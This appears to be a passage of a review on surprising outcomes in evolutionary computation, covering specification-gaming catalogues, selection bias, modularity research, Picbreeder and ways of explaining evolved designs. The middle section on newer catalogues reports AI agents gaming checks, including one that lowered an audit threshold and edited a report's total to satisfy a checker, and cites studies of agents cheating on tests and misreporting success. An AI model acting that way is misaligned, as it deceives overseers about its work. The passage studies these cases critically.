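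The collection attributes the zero in Feldt's case to a floating-point overflow, but a floating-point number that grows too large normally becomes infinity. A whole-number counter with a maximum of 65,535 does return to 0 when a program adds 1 to 65,535. The collection's account is therefore missing some detail of the calculation.

The same category includes a tournament at the University of Texas at Austin in which students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose extremely distant squares. It won many games by choosing one on its first move, because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. A program that stored every square in a rectangle would need to store a trillion squares to include a move a million squares away both horizontally and vertically.

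The third category contains valid solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations. One team used quality-diversity search, which keeps the best design for each of many kinds of behaviour, to find gaits for a simulated six-legged robot. The search looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team thought walking with no foot touching the ground was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

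The last category is convergence with biology. In Tom Ray's Tierra, small self-copying programs competed for a computer's memory and processor time. Some evolved into parasites, which lacked the code for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's instead.

Many stories would fit more than one category. The elbow-walking robot counts as a valid solution partly because the test ignored the first few tenths of a second, while the robot was still turning over. In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that it could not open, and the search found a way to hit a box that made the box force the fingers apart and lodge between them. The collection lists this under debugging, although the researchers disabled the gripper on purpose and the grasp was a sound solution to the task.

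A search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms placed all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out. After the physicists corrected the model, the search found arrangements that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. This case looks like a simulator exploit, but the collection files it under misspecified fitness. Because the boundaries between categories are so loose, the number of stories in each is weak evidence of which problem is most common.

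### Krakovna's list

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, began a public list of specification gaming examples in April 2018. Its entry rule is narrower, calling for clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions, according to a March 2026 copy of the page preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*. This rule excludes welcome surprises such as elbow walking and most of the resemblances to biology.

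The list covers more methods than the Lehman collection, including reinforcement learning as well as evolution. In one of its best-known entries, a boat-racing program from OpenAI circled, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

The list of specification gaming examples started with about 30 entries, and Krakovna and colleagues put it at around 60 in 2020. A later copy has about 70. In March 2026, the page still had a form for submitting examples. The list's growth does not measure how often specification gaming happens. According to *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a burst of attention brought in new examples.

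The two collections also overlap, because Krakovna built the list by combining earlier ones, including the Lehman collection. Feldt's aircraft appears in both, but this repetition is not evidence that such cases are more common.

### Newer and larger catalogues

Recent catalogues mostly cover AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for examples of agents misbehaving, which received 295 submissions and gave prizes to nine. In one winning submission, an agent had to audit transactions, and a checking program reported that the agent had flagged too few. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000 and edited the total in the report.

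The contest's criteria openly favoured memorable cases, and included "viral potential", novelty and a threat that non-experts could easily understand. Entrants could also keep adjusting a scenario until the agent misbehaved. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from finding misbehaviour that nobody had tried to provoke.

*Terminal Wrench* (2026) is much larger, with 3,632 records of exploits in 331 task environments. It started from 1,860 tasks, and agents were told to look for ways to pass without doing the work as intended. This suggests that at least 18% of those tasks had a loophole an agent could find when asked. It does not measure how often agents use loopholes without such instructions.

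*RH-Detect* (2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets into 92,761 rows, with six categories of specification gaming. It is useful for testing detectors of this behaviour. But its size depends on what the original datasets contained, so it gives no better estimate of how often the behaviour occurs than Krakovna's 70 examples do.

### What chosen cases can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. For example, one evolved program deleted its answer files, so it is wrong to assume that evolved programs never would.

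A collection can also show that the same fault recurs in unrelated projects. In Feldt's simulator and in two of the GenProg experiments, a missing or broken result received an excellent score. A programmer can guard against this by giving such results the worst possible score, even without knowing how common the fault is.

Collections are also harder to dismiss than single stories. People often dismiss one loophole by saying that the designer could have closed it, but this is less convincing for fifty loopholes, because the designer would have had to anticipate them all.

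These cases do not show how often evolutionary search produces surprising results. Lehman and colleagues did not ask for experiments that went as expected, so they do not know how many there were. The 32 chosen stories could have come from 3,200 experiments or from 3.2 million, and such results would be a thousand times rarer in the second case.

Selective reporting can reverse which problems look more common. Suppose that in 1,000 experiments, ten simulated robots fly away because of a bug, and 200 designs are tuned too closely to their test. If researchers submit half of the flying robots but only one in a hundred of the over-tuned designs, the editors receive five reports of the first problem and two of the second. Readers would conclude that flying robots were more common, although over-tuned designs occurred 20 times as often.

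Other cases go unreported because nobody notices them. In University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026), a lecturer describes asking a student to evolve a virtual robot with a standard genetic algorithm. The student's graph looked like that of a successful run, with the best score rising and then levelling off. The lecturer knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the robot flying away by exploiting a bug in the simulated physics. The true rate of exploits could therefore be higher than researchers' reports suggest, though it could also be lower than a collection of striking cases suggests.

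### Surprise depends on the observer

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as seeing an outcome that differs significantly from what one expected, so it depends on the researcher as well as the design. The Tsukuba lecturer suspected trouble in a graph that had satisfied the student, so the same robot would have surprised one of them more than the other. Lehman and colleagues note that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about evolution. A survey might therefore find surprise becoming less common simply because researchers had more experience.

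Researchers can also fail to recognise that a result is surprising. Carole Knibbe helped develop Aevol, a computer model of evolving genomes, and noticed that genome size depended on the mutation rate. She considered this trivial until she mentioned it to Laurent Duret, a bioinformatician she met in a corridor. Duret was struck that the relationship also held for the parts of the genome that contain no genes, a result no model had predicted.

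Most of these stories seem obvious to readers once someone has explained them. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for it, and argue that researchers are well placed to report their own surprise. That is reasonable for recent results, but such reports are less reliable for experiments from the 1990s, which people may have retold for years before writing them down for a paper in 2018. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by recording what they expect before a run.

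### Is surprise universal?

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception", and suggest that it may be a universal property of complex evolving systems. The variety of their cases, which involve robots, games, lenses and self-copying programs, gives this some support, since the surprises cannot all be due to one simulator or one careless team.

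A call for surprising stories cannot turn up a counterexample, because a researcher whose system had behaved predictably for ten years would have had nothing to submit. The 32 cases show that surprises occur in many evolving systems, but they don't show that surprises occur in all or even most of them.

The paper also argues from theory that evolutionary algorithms could produce results their programmers did not foresee, because computer scientists have proved that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. But a result can be unpredictable without being surprising, as with a coin toss.

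The claim that surprise is "universal" is also hard to test because surprise depends on the observer. Almost any complex system will surprise someone who knows little about it. A testable claim would specify who made the prediction, what they knew and how far the result had to differ from it. Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers about how often they experience surprise, which would at least include those with nothing unusual to report.

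### Counting every run

To measure how often exploits occur, researchers need to define an exploit before they start and record every run, including the dull and failed ones. They also need to inspect ordinary-looking successes as carefully as strange ones. The study of the 26-second walking robot did part of this by reporting all 100 trials. Every design had legs, which is a much stronger finding than one robot with legs would have been.

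The closest study of specification gaming in an evolutionary search comes from Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*. Language models proposed changes to graphics-processor kernels for 22 tasks. Each search kept one program and replaced it only when a new version scored higher. Of 65 completed searches, 53 ended with a program at least 5% faster than the original on the settings used for scoring. Gallego then tested each winner on a setting that had played no part in the search. Sixteen of the 53, or 30%, gave wrong answers or failed to keep even a 5% improvement. An audit found several reasons:

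| Reason for failing the new test | Programs |
|---|---|
| Tuned to the scored settings, with little or no gain elsewhere | 9 |
| Gave wrong answers on settings that the search never tested | 2 |
| Used a method that suited the scored data but not other data | 3 |
| Was a real improvement, but the hardware left no room for a gain | 2 |

In one typical case, one parameter was set to 2 in every scored setting. The winning program had a special fast path for 2 and ran 8.14 times as fast as the original. When the parameter was 3, it ran at 0.90 times the original speed. Collections contain few cases like this, perhaps because they don't make good anecdotes.

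Four more programs were tuned to particular settings but passed the final test, because the task descriptions had accidentally revealed what it would be. When Gallego hid this information and repeated the searches, all four tricks disappeared. Gallego argues that the 30% figure understates the problem because it leaves out these four programs. But it also includes the five programs in the last two rows of the table, which were not tuned to particular settings. Removing those five and adding the four gives 15 of 53, or 28%, so the two corrections nearly cancel.

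The 30% figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 53 winners. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 44% if the searches were independent, but they were not fully independent because different models worked on the same tasks. The figure also applies only to kernels written by language models, so it can't be used to estimate how often evolved walkers score points by falling over.

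*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows how to define cheating in advance. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent would fail that test or report it, so any agent that passed it had cheated. The researchers stated which sessions they left out of the count. The faulty test makes cheating easy to identify, but the measured rate of cheating applies only to tasks where an honest agent cannot pass every test.

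Conditions like these can greatly change the result. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites one study in which a model tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on a set of programming tasks, and another in which nearly 2% of real coding sessions contained severe cases of misreporting success or evading checks. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, with some comparisons showing an increase and one a decrease.

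## Why some evolved designs are hard to explain

Most of the surprising designs in these collections are easy to explain. The towers that fell over, the program that deleted its answer files and the network that alternated between eating and not eating all puzzled somebody at first because they were unfamiliar, but a sentence or two is enough to describe how each got its score.

A design can also behave in a familiar way and still be hard to explain. Sims's swimmers paddled in easily recognisable ways, but Sims could not easily work out how some of their brains produced the motion. How strange a design looks is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to explain. People have proposed several other causes of the difficulty, some of which fit the cases better than others.

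### Effects missing from the usual model

Engineers explain a machine with a simplified model, such as a logic diagram, which leaves out effects they normally suppress. Thompson's tone-sorting circuit used one of those effects to measure time, so nobody could have found its timer by studying its logic diagram. A later circuit that evolved on four chips at once needed no such effect and was easier to explain.

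Evolved designs can be hard to explain even when no physics is missing. A simulator can calculate the current at every point of an evolved radio chip, but nobody can yet say why some of the layouts work so well. An evolved neural network in software has no hidden physics, because anyone can print out every number in it. Explaining either design requires a shorter description than the full list of currents or numbers.

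### Parts left over from earlier designs

Evolutionary search removes a useless part only if the part lowers the score or a random mutation happens to delete it. Thompson's circuit contained many idle cells, and the program behind one of NASA's evolved antennas made far more turns than it needed.

Leftover parts make a design take longer to analyze. If only 10 of a design's 40 parts matter, someone who knows which 10 has to check 45 pairs for interactions, while someone who doesn't has to check all 780.

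Redundant parts are more misleading than parts that do nothing. If either of two parts can do a job alone, removing just one changes nothing, so each looks useless when tested separately. Thompson avoided this mistake by leaving a cell disabled, if disabling it did no harm, while he tested the next.

But clearing away the leftovers does not guarantee an explanation. Thompson identified the cells that mattered, and the timer was still a mystery.

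### Behaviour that depends on the surroundings

Sometimes the explanation lies partly outside the component that people are examining. For example, the half-blind network of the robot that circled a room in 90° turns does not fully explain how the robot avoided the walls, because this also required exact turns and a room of the right shape.

A robot's performance can likewise depend on how its body and controller work together. Some of the soft walking robots' speed came from the fit between their shape and muscles, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

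Researchers explained the circling robot once they considered the room as well as the robot. When a behavior depends on both a design and its surroundings, examining only one misleads people, but the design can still be explained. The explanation for the robot, though, may not apply in another room.

### No record of anyone's reasons

An engineer can explain why a bolt is where it is, or someone can look it up in the drawings. An evolved design has at most a record of its lineage, which shows what changed and whether the fitness score rose, but not why the change helped.

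A design's lineage can also show why a feature was first kept rather than what it does now. Lehman and colleagues describe exaptation, in which evolution puts an existing structure to a new use. According to a leading theory, for example, feathers first helped dinosaurs control their temperature and only later helped birds fly. Similarly, the ancestors of an evolved picture of a skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish (Woolley and Stanley, 2011, *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*). The people who selected those pictures were not trying to make a skull, so knowing why they kept a curve does little to explain what the curve does in the skull.

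The lack of records probably matters less than it seems. Thompson and Layzell explained most of the tone-sorting circuit without any designer's notes. Written reasons can also be wrong. For example, a language model wrote comments describing simple puzzles as requiring advanced skills.

### Parts with separate jobs

The most thoroughly tested cause is that a typical search does not reward designs for having parts with separate jobs. People usually explain a machine by identifying what each part does (functional decomposition), which works only if the parts affect each other weakly enough to be studied alone.

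A network can be harder to explain when its neurons mix parts of a problem that could be handled separately. For example, suppose a network takes eight black or white pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and must answer "yes" only if certain patterns appear on both sides. There are 256 possible inputs. If one part of the network handles the left side, another handles the right and a third combines their answers, an analyst can check 16 cases for each side and 4 for the combination, or 36 in total. If every neuron responds to both sides, the analyst may have to check all 256.

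*Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post, contrasts the messy results of evolutionary algorithms with the modularity of living things. Many proteins, for example, have subunits that keep working when biologists attach them to other proteins. Living things also evolved, so something other than evolution itself must account for the difference.

### Goals that change

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that changing goals explain the difference. They evolved networks, including logic circuits, and changed the goal from time to time while keeping the same sub-goals. In a changing version of their eight-pixel task, the network must first detect objects on both sides, then on either side, then on both again. The sub-goals, recognising an object on the left and recognising one on the right, stay the same throughout.

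Networks that evolved under a constant goal usually had no clear modules. When the goals changed in this way, the networks evolved a module for each sub-goal, and evolution quickly rewired the connections between modules each time the goal changed. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) adds that under a constant goal, even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that raise its score and blur its modules.

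Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, presented a version simple enough to solve with algebra. A toy network with two inputs, x and y, gives the flavour of such a model:

output 1 = ax + by

output 2 = cx + dy

The network is modular if b and c are both zero, because each output then depends on only one input. Suppose the goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (2, 3). Any weights with a + b = 2 and c + d = 3 will do, and almost none of these solutions are modular. Now suppose the goal sometimes switches to turning (1, −1) into (2, −3), which requires a − b = 2 and c − d = −3. This goal also has infinitely many solutions, but only the modular solution a = 2, b = 0, c = 0 and d = 3 satisfies both goals. A population near that solution needs to change least when the goal switches.

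It is less clear how much of nature's modularity arose this way. The 2007 paper's results from the chemical networks of bacteria supported a link between modularity and changeable environments, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) questions that link.

### A cost for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks without changing the goal. In 50 trials on the eight-pixel task, they selected only for performance, the share of the 256 patterns that a network classified correctly. In another 50, they also selected for a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections. The cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, so performance mattered more.

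They measured modularity with a widely used number called Q. A program looks for the division of the network that makes Q as high as possible, where:

Q = share of connections that stay within a module − share expected in a comparable random network

If a network is divided into two equal groups of nodes, about half of its connections would fall within a group by chance. If 90% of them do, the network's modularity, Q, is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

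After 25,000 generations, the two sets of networks were very different:

| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with one node that solved the left side and another that solved the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
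| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The adaptation tests used extra trials, so that every network started with a perfect score on its first task.

To find out why selection for performance alone did not produce modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at every combination of modularity and amount of wiring. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, including many that were tangled and used a lot of wiring. Selection for performance does not favor a modular perfect network over a tangled one, and a network can be tangled in many ways. But most of the perfect networks with the least wiring were modular, so selecting for less wiring moved the population towards them.

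The extra demand improved performance. Clune and colleagues suggest this is because the networks evolved under it had fewer connections to tune, and because a mutation in a modular network disturbs only one part of it.

The effect did not depend on the layout of the pixels, since it persisted when the team shuffled the positions of the inputs and when the cost was simply the number of connections. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a connection cost also produced hierarchy, with modules inside larger modules. Without the cost, networks did not become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks.

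Neither experiment tested whether people could explain the modular networks more easily. Q measures only how a network is wired. Clune and colleagues also had networks tell whether any four pixels were black, a task that cannot be split into left and right. The connection cost raised Q there too, so a high Q does not prove that each module has a function anyone could name. Even on the task that can be split, 44% of the trials with a connection cost did not separate the left inputs from the right.

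The other cases fit this explanation fairly well. The scoring for the tone-sorting circuit and NASA's antennas did not reward separate parts. The circuit still had something like a division of labour, in which one part oscillated and others turned the oscillation into a steady output. Modules are less likely to evolve without pressure for them, but they can still appear.

### Pictures that people bred

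The best evidence that evolution can produce tidy designs without a connection cost comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from 2008 until around 2016. A small neural network drew each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked, and the site made mutated copies of the networks behind them. The networks started small and grew. Visitors could continue from pictures others had published, and the site had no overall target.

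In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared three of these networks, which produce pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, with copies trained by gradient descent. They first rewrote each evolved network as a standard layered network that made exactly the same calculation. They then kept the layers, replaced the connection weights with random ones, and trained the network for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. The resulting pictures looked practically identical to the originals.

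The evolved skull network and its trained copy differed internally. A neuron's responses across all the pixels form a picture, so the team could see everything each neuron did. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and lasted to the end, and some neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. The trained copy had 12 layers of irregular patches, and the symmetry appeared only in the final output.

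The team also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved networks, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the copies, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call this disorder a "fractured entangled representation" because the network splits one regularity into several disconnected pieces and mixes it with unrelated regularities.

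The researchers tested whether the disorder came only from how they had examined the trained networks. They combined neurons in other ways and changed many weights at once in random directions, but the disorder remained. It also appeared in networks with a simpler, more common kind of neuron.

Three pictures are a small sample, and people judged the tidiness by eye. The paper shows selected weight changes, though the team released all of them. Visitors to Picbreeder may have preferred regular pictures whose offspring varied in interesting ways, a kind of selection few engineering projects use.

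### Was it evolution or the lack of a target?

The two kinds of network differed in several ways at once. People chose the parents of the evolved networks, the networks grew as they evolved, and nobody had set a target. Woolley and Stanley had already tested the effect of a target. They took the evolutionary algorithm from Picbreeder, replaced the visitors with a score for resemblance to a chosen picture, and tried to evolve six of the site's pictures again. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations:

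| Target | Successful runs | Connections in the original | Average connections when evolved again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 12 | none succeeded |
| Butterfly | 0 | 75 | none succeeded |
| Skull | 0 | 57 | none succeeded |

People needed only 74 generations to breed the skull image. Woolley and Stanley argue that scoring images by their resemblance to a target rewards small patches that each make the picture slightly more similar but also add more structure. This score would have rejected the early ancestors of the original eye image because they looked nothing like an eye.

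The extra connections may instead have accumulated over time, whatever the goal was, because nothing in the score favoured small networks. The successful runs for the simple pattern took an average of 3,774 generations, while the original came from the first generation. A large network is also not necessarily tangled.

Kumar and colleagues expect the same disorder from evolutionary algorithms that pursue a single fixed objective, as almost every search for a robot, circuit or antenna does. Picbreeder is therefore good evidence that evolution in general is not to blame, but it does not show that evolving towards a score produces tidy designs.

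### Other routes to tidy networks

Gradient descent can also produce more orderly networks under some conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave it new weights and trained it, and some of its neurons became symmetrical. They also trained densely connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons that closely duplicated others. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns clearer, so part of the disorder was redundancy. The method worked best at a particular number of layers, which varied by picture.

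In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed how a network was trained but kept its wiring the same. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activity, and rewarded the first for activity that was easy to compress. This gave a gradient-trained butterfly network a much more regular internal structure without any breeding.

Another experiment suggests that varied data may be enough. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of symbols. Five hidden processes jointly determined each symbol, and the data did not label them. Tracking every combination of their states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 independent numbers, but the trained networks used about 10, which matches the 5 × 2 = 10 needed to track each process separately.

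These results need not contradict those of Kumar and colleagues. A single picture of a skull contains only one combination of eyes and mouth, so training a network on it does little to make the network handle them separately. The sequences contained many combinations of the five processes, much as Kashtan and Alon's changing goals combined the same sub-goals in different ways.

Tidiness has at least one practical benefit. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks to change part of a picture and then change it back. The evolved networks damaged the rest of the picture much less than the gradient-trained copies. The advantage depended on the change suiting the network's existing organisation, and a large or incompatible change could still break it. Lehman and Stanley also worked on the 2025 comparison and the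 compression method, so the study by Do and colleagues is a more independent follow-up.

Nobody yet knows whether the choices of Picbreeder's human visitors were essential to the tidy internal structure of its networks. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models replaced the visitors. The models took smaller steps between published pictures, and their collections were less varied and less evocative. The team did not aim to reproduce the tidy structure of the original networks.

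### Familiar solutions

Evolved designs are often more familiar than their reputation suggests. Sims's swimmers evolved flippers and tails, some of Cheney's soft robots moved like inchworms, and one evolutionary search produced a standard type of antenna. Someone who knows how an inchworm moves can make a good first guess about how those robots move.

Some of this resemblance comes from the researchers' own choices. Sims's encoding made it easy to repeat a limb or body segment, and the picture-drawing networks were inspired by the way embryos develop. People are also more likely to notice a robot that moves like a caterpillar than one whose movement doesn't resemble anything familiar.

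A shared cause is better evidence of convergence than a shared appearance. Animal nervous systems are modular, and they seem to keep their wiring short. In Clune and colleagues' experiments, networks became modular when selection penalized wiring and mostly did not when there was no penalty. This may explain why both are modular, and researchers can test the explanation by changing the penalty.

Even a perfect outward match can hide a different mechanism, as it did in the two skull networks.

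## Methods for explaining an evolved design

Watching an evolved design is often not enough to explain it, so researchers also remove parts, trace its ancestors, follow a machine's internal state or fit a simpler model to the design. None of these methods reveals everything people may want to know.

Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, distinguish between evolving a solution simple enough to understand without help and explaining a complicated one afterwards. They report growing support for the first approach where possible, because a later explanation is usually an approximation that omits some of the solution's behaviour and may get some of it wrong. But some problems have no simple solution that works well enough.

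### Removing parts

Ablation can mislead when a design has redundant parts. For example, a circuit might have two parts, A and B, that each detect a signal, and a third, C, that passes it to the output. The circuit needs C and at least one detector.

| Parts removed | Does the circuit still work? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| A | Yes |
| B | Yes |
| C | No |
| A and B | No |

If a design needs part C and either A or B, someone who removes one part at a time will conclude that C is the only part that matters, although C does nothing useful alone. Removing parts in pairs shows that the design also needs A or B, but the number of tests grows quickly. A design with 60 parts needs 60 single removals, 1,770 pairs, and 34,220 triples in case a part has two spares.

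Thompson's shortcut was to test parts in sequence and leave out each one that proved harmless to remove. This takes far fewer tests, but the result depends on the order. If the circuit needs only one of parts A and B, whichever is tested first is removed, and the other then looks essential. Either order leaves a working set of parts but doesn't reveal that the circuit had a spare.

Hidden spares caused a miscount in an experiment reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003). The experiment used Avida, a system in which self-copying programs like those in Ofria's experiment earned extra processing time by performing logic functions on 32-digit binary numbers. The hardest function, EQU ("equals"), returns 1 wherever two numbers have the same digit and 0 elsewhere, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The programs had only one logic instruction, nand,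 and had to execute it at least five times to perform EQU.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues took the first program to perform it in each of these populations, replaced each instruction in turn with one that did nothing, and counted how many replacements destroyed EQU. The counts ranged from 17 to 43. The count of 17 looked too low, because the shortest program they could write by hand needed 19 instructions. They found that the evolved program was partly redundant, so replacing one instruction at a time did not reveal every instruction it used. They therefore treat all the counts as minimums.

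Ablation can also show how many parts different functions share. In the most closely studied population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for EQU. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of those 35, so the program had no separate EQU module.

### Tracing ancestors

Researchers use lineage analysis to find the change that introduced a feature and what had to be in place before it. A computer can record every parent and child in a population, which biologists can rarely do. In the same population, Lenski and colleagues traced the most common final program back to an ancestor that could copy itself but perform no logic functions. They counted a step whenever an offspring differed genetically from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it.

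One of the most harmful mutations, at step 110, destroyed a simpler function, NAND, and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs had the resulting genotype, yet one of them produced the mutation that created EQU. To test whether EQU required the harmful mutation, or whether that mutation had survived only because EQU arose next, the team reversed it in the program that had just gained EQU, and the program lost EQU.

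The rewards explain why selection favoured the pair of mutations. NAND multiplied a program's reward by 2 and EQU by 32. The mutation that created EQU also destroyed another function, AND, which had been worth a factor of 4. Together, the two steps therefore changed the reward by:

32 ÷ (2 × 4) = 4

A fourfold gain easily made up for the temporary loss, unless the program also became much slower at copying itself.

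In five of the 23 populations, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful. Reversing the harmful mutation destroyed EQU in three of these populations but not in the other two, where it had apparently been carried along without contributing to EQU. Without the reversals, the record would have shown only that one mutation came before the other.

The team also tested a broader explanation, that EQU evolved by building on simpler functions. In 50 new populations, they rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved. When they withdrew the reward for just one or two simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. EQU therefore depended on having some simpler functions to build on, but not on any particular one. The number of steps it took ranged from 51 to 721, so the lineage of one program can explain how that program evolved without showing a route that all such programs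 must take.

Tracing a design's ancestry is especially useful for explaining parts that do nothing. Lehman and colleagues describe a swimming creature, evolved by Krčah, with a small fin on its back that looked deliberately placed. The fin began as a large random block on an early ancestor. Krčah's mutations could not delete a body part completely, so when the block got in the way, evolution shrank it to the minimum size and moved it to where it did least harm. An ablation test might have shown that the fin was useless, but not why it was there.

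Full records of ancestry take up a lot of memory. *Phylotrack* (2024) provides software that saves space by pruning the family tree. *Trust, but Verify* (2026) describes a method for very large populations on a single giant chip. It estimates ancestry from markers in the genomes instead of recording parents, much as biologists use DNA barcodes to identify related organisms. Because the resulting family tree is an estimate, a researcher who wants to reverse one particular mutation may still need a full record.

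### Following an agent and its surroundings

Dynamical analysis suits behaviour that depends on a machine's surroundings because it treats the machine and its surroundings as one system. It describes the system's state with a set of numbers and studies the rules by which those numbers change.

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, used dynamical analysis to explain a simulated agent that caught falling circles and avoided falling diamonds. The agent could move only left and right, sensed objects with seven rays, and had 14 neurons. Sixteen numbers described the whole system, one for each neuron and two for the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. The best agent from 14 runs of evolution scored 97% on 10,000 random trials. It scanned back and forth beneath each object before settling under it or moving away.

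The neurons took time to respond. If a neuron's total input stays at I, its state s changes according to:

rate of change of s = (I − s) ÷ τ

The time constant τ sets how slowly the neuron responds. With a constant input, the neuron's state after a time τ still has about 37% of the distance to its final value left to cover. During a fall the input keeps changing, so the neurons always lag behind it, and the same view of an object can lead to different movements depending on what the agent saw just before.

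Beer calculated how fast the agent would eventually move if an object were held still at each position in its view. In some regions the agent would move towards the object, in others it would move away, and in a few it would stop. When the object fell, the lag in the neurons made the agent overshoot, which produced the scanning. A circle eventually entered a central region where the agent came to rest beneath it. A diamond is wider and touches the rays differently, which enlarged the regions where the agent moved away.

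This explanation led to the surprising prediction that the agent should also catch some diamonds much wider than any it had met during evolution. Beer tested diamonds of increasing width and found two new ranges in which the agent caught them, starting close to the predicted widths.

Another test combined dynamical analysis with ablation. According to the analysis, neuron 12 stopped the final scan by inhibiting neuron 9. Beer cut that connection only when a circle entered the central region, and the agent moved past the circle and avoided it. A permanent cut could also have disrupted the earlier scans, so it would have been weaker evidence of what the connection did at that moment.

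The agent's ability to tell the shapes apart depended on the object falling and the agent moving, not on a fixed rule in its neurons. When Beer held an object still very close to the agent, the agent centred itself under a diamond and avoided a circle, the reverse of its normal behaviour. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's paper, Andy Clark notes that sorting objects seems at first like a task people would explain by dividing it into parts.

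Nobody can picture 16 dimensions, so Beer plotted three at a time. Paths that cross in such a plot may be far apart in a dimension it leaves out, so Beer checked an important crossing in other plots. Explaining one agent with 14 neurons took a long paper, and Beer did not establish whether the other successful agents worked in the same way.

### Mapping many designs at once

Quality-diversity search shows which kinds of design are possible and how well the best of each kind performs, but it does not explain how an individual design works. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used it to help a six-legged robot recover from damage.

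The MAP-Elites algorithm sorted the gaits of a six-legged robot by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Five possible values for each of six feet gave a map of 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The algorithm began with random gaits and put each into its cell. It then repeatedly picked a gait from the map, mutated a copy and simulated it. It stored the copy if the matching cell was empty or held a slower gait, which the copy replaced. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks, the map held roughly 13,000 gaits.

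MAP-Elites can keep designs that an ordinary search would lose, because a gait competes only with others in its own cell. With the toy walkers, a designer could use body tilt as one dimension of the map. The level walker G and the pitching walker H would then occupy different cells, and H's faster descendants could not replace G.

This search produced the robot that walked on its elbows. It filled the map's cell for gaits in which no foot touched the ground. The map recorded only six zeros and a speed for it, so the team had to watch a video to learn how it moved.

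A map like this is good at showing trade-offs. A designer can compare cells to see how much speed the robot loses if it uses one leg less. When the real robot lost its left middle leg, the predicted fast gaits no longer worked in large areas of the map. Some of the gaits that still worked well were in cells where that leg had spent little time on the ground.

The robot used the map to choose which gaits to try. In four damage tests, a standard gait reached only about 0.04 m/s. The robot usually found a replacement in about a minute, after eight trials, without diagnosing what had broken. Typical speeds with the replacement gaits ranged from 0.17 to 0.24 m/s.

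The robot recovered about as well when the researchers built maps from six measurements picked at random from a list of 63, so the original map does not show that foot contact determines a gait's speed. The search may also have missed some behaviours, so an empty cell does not prove that a behaviour is impossible. All the speeds in the original map came from a simulator.

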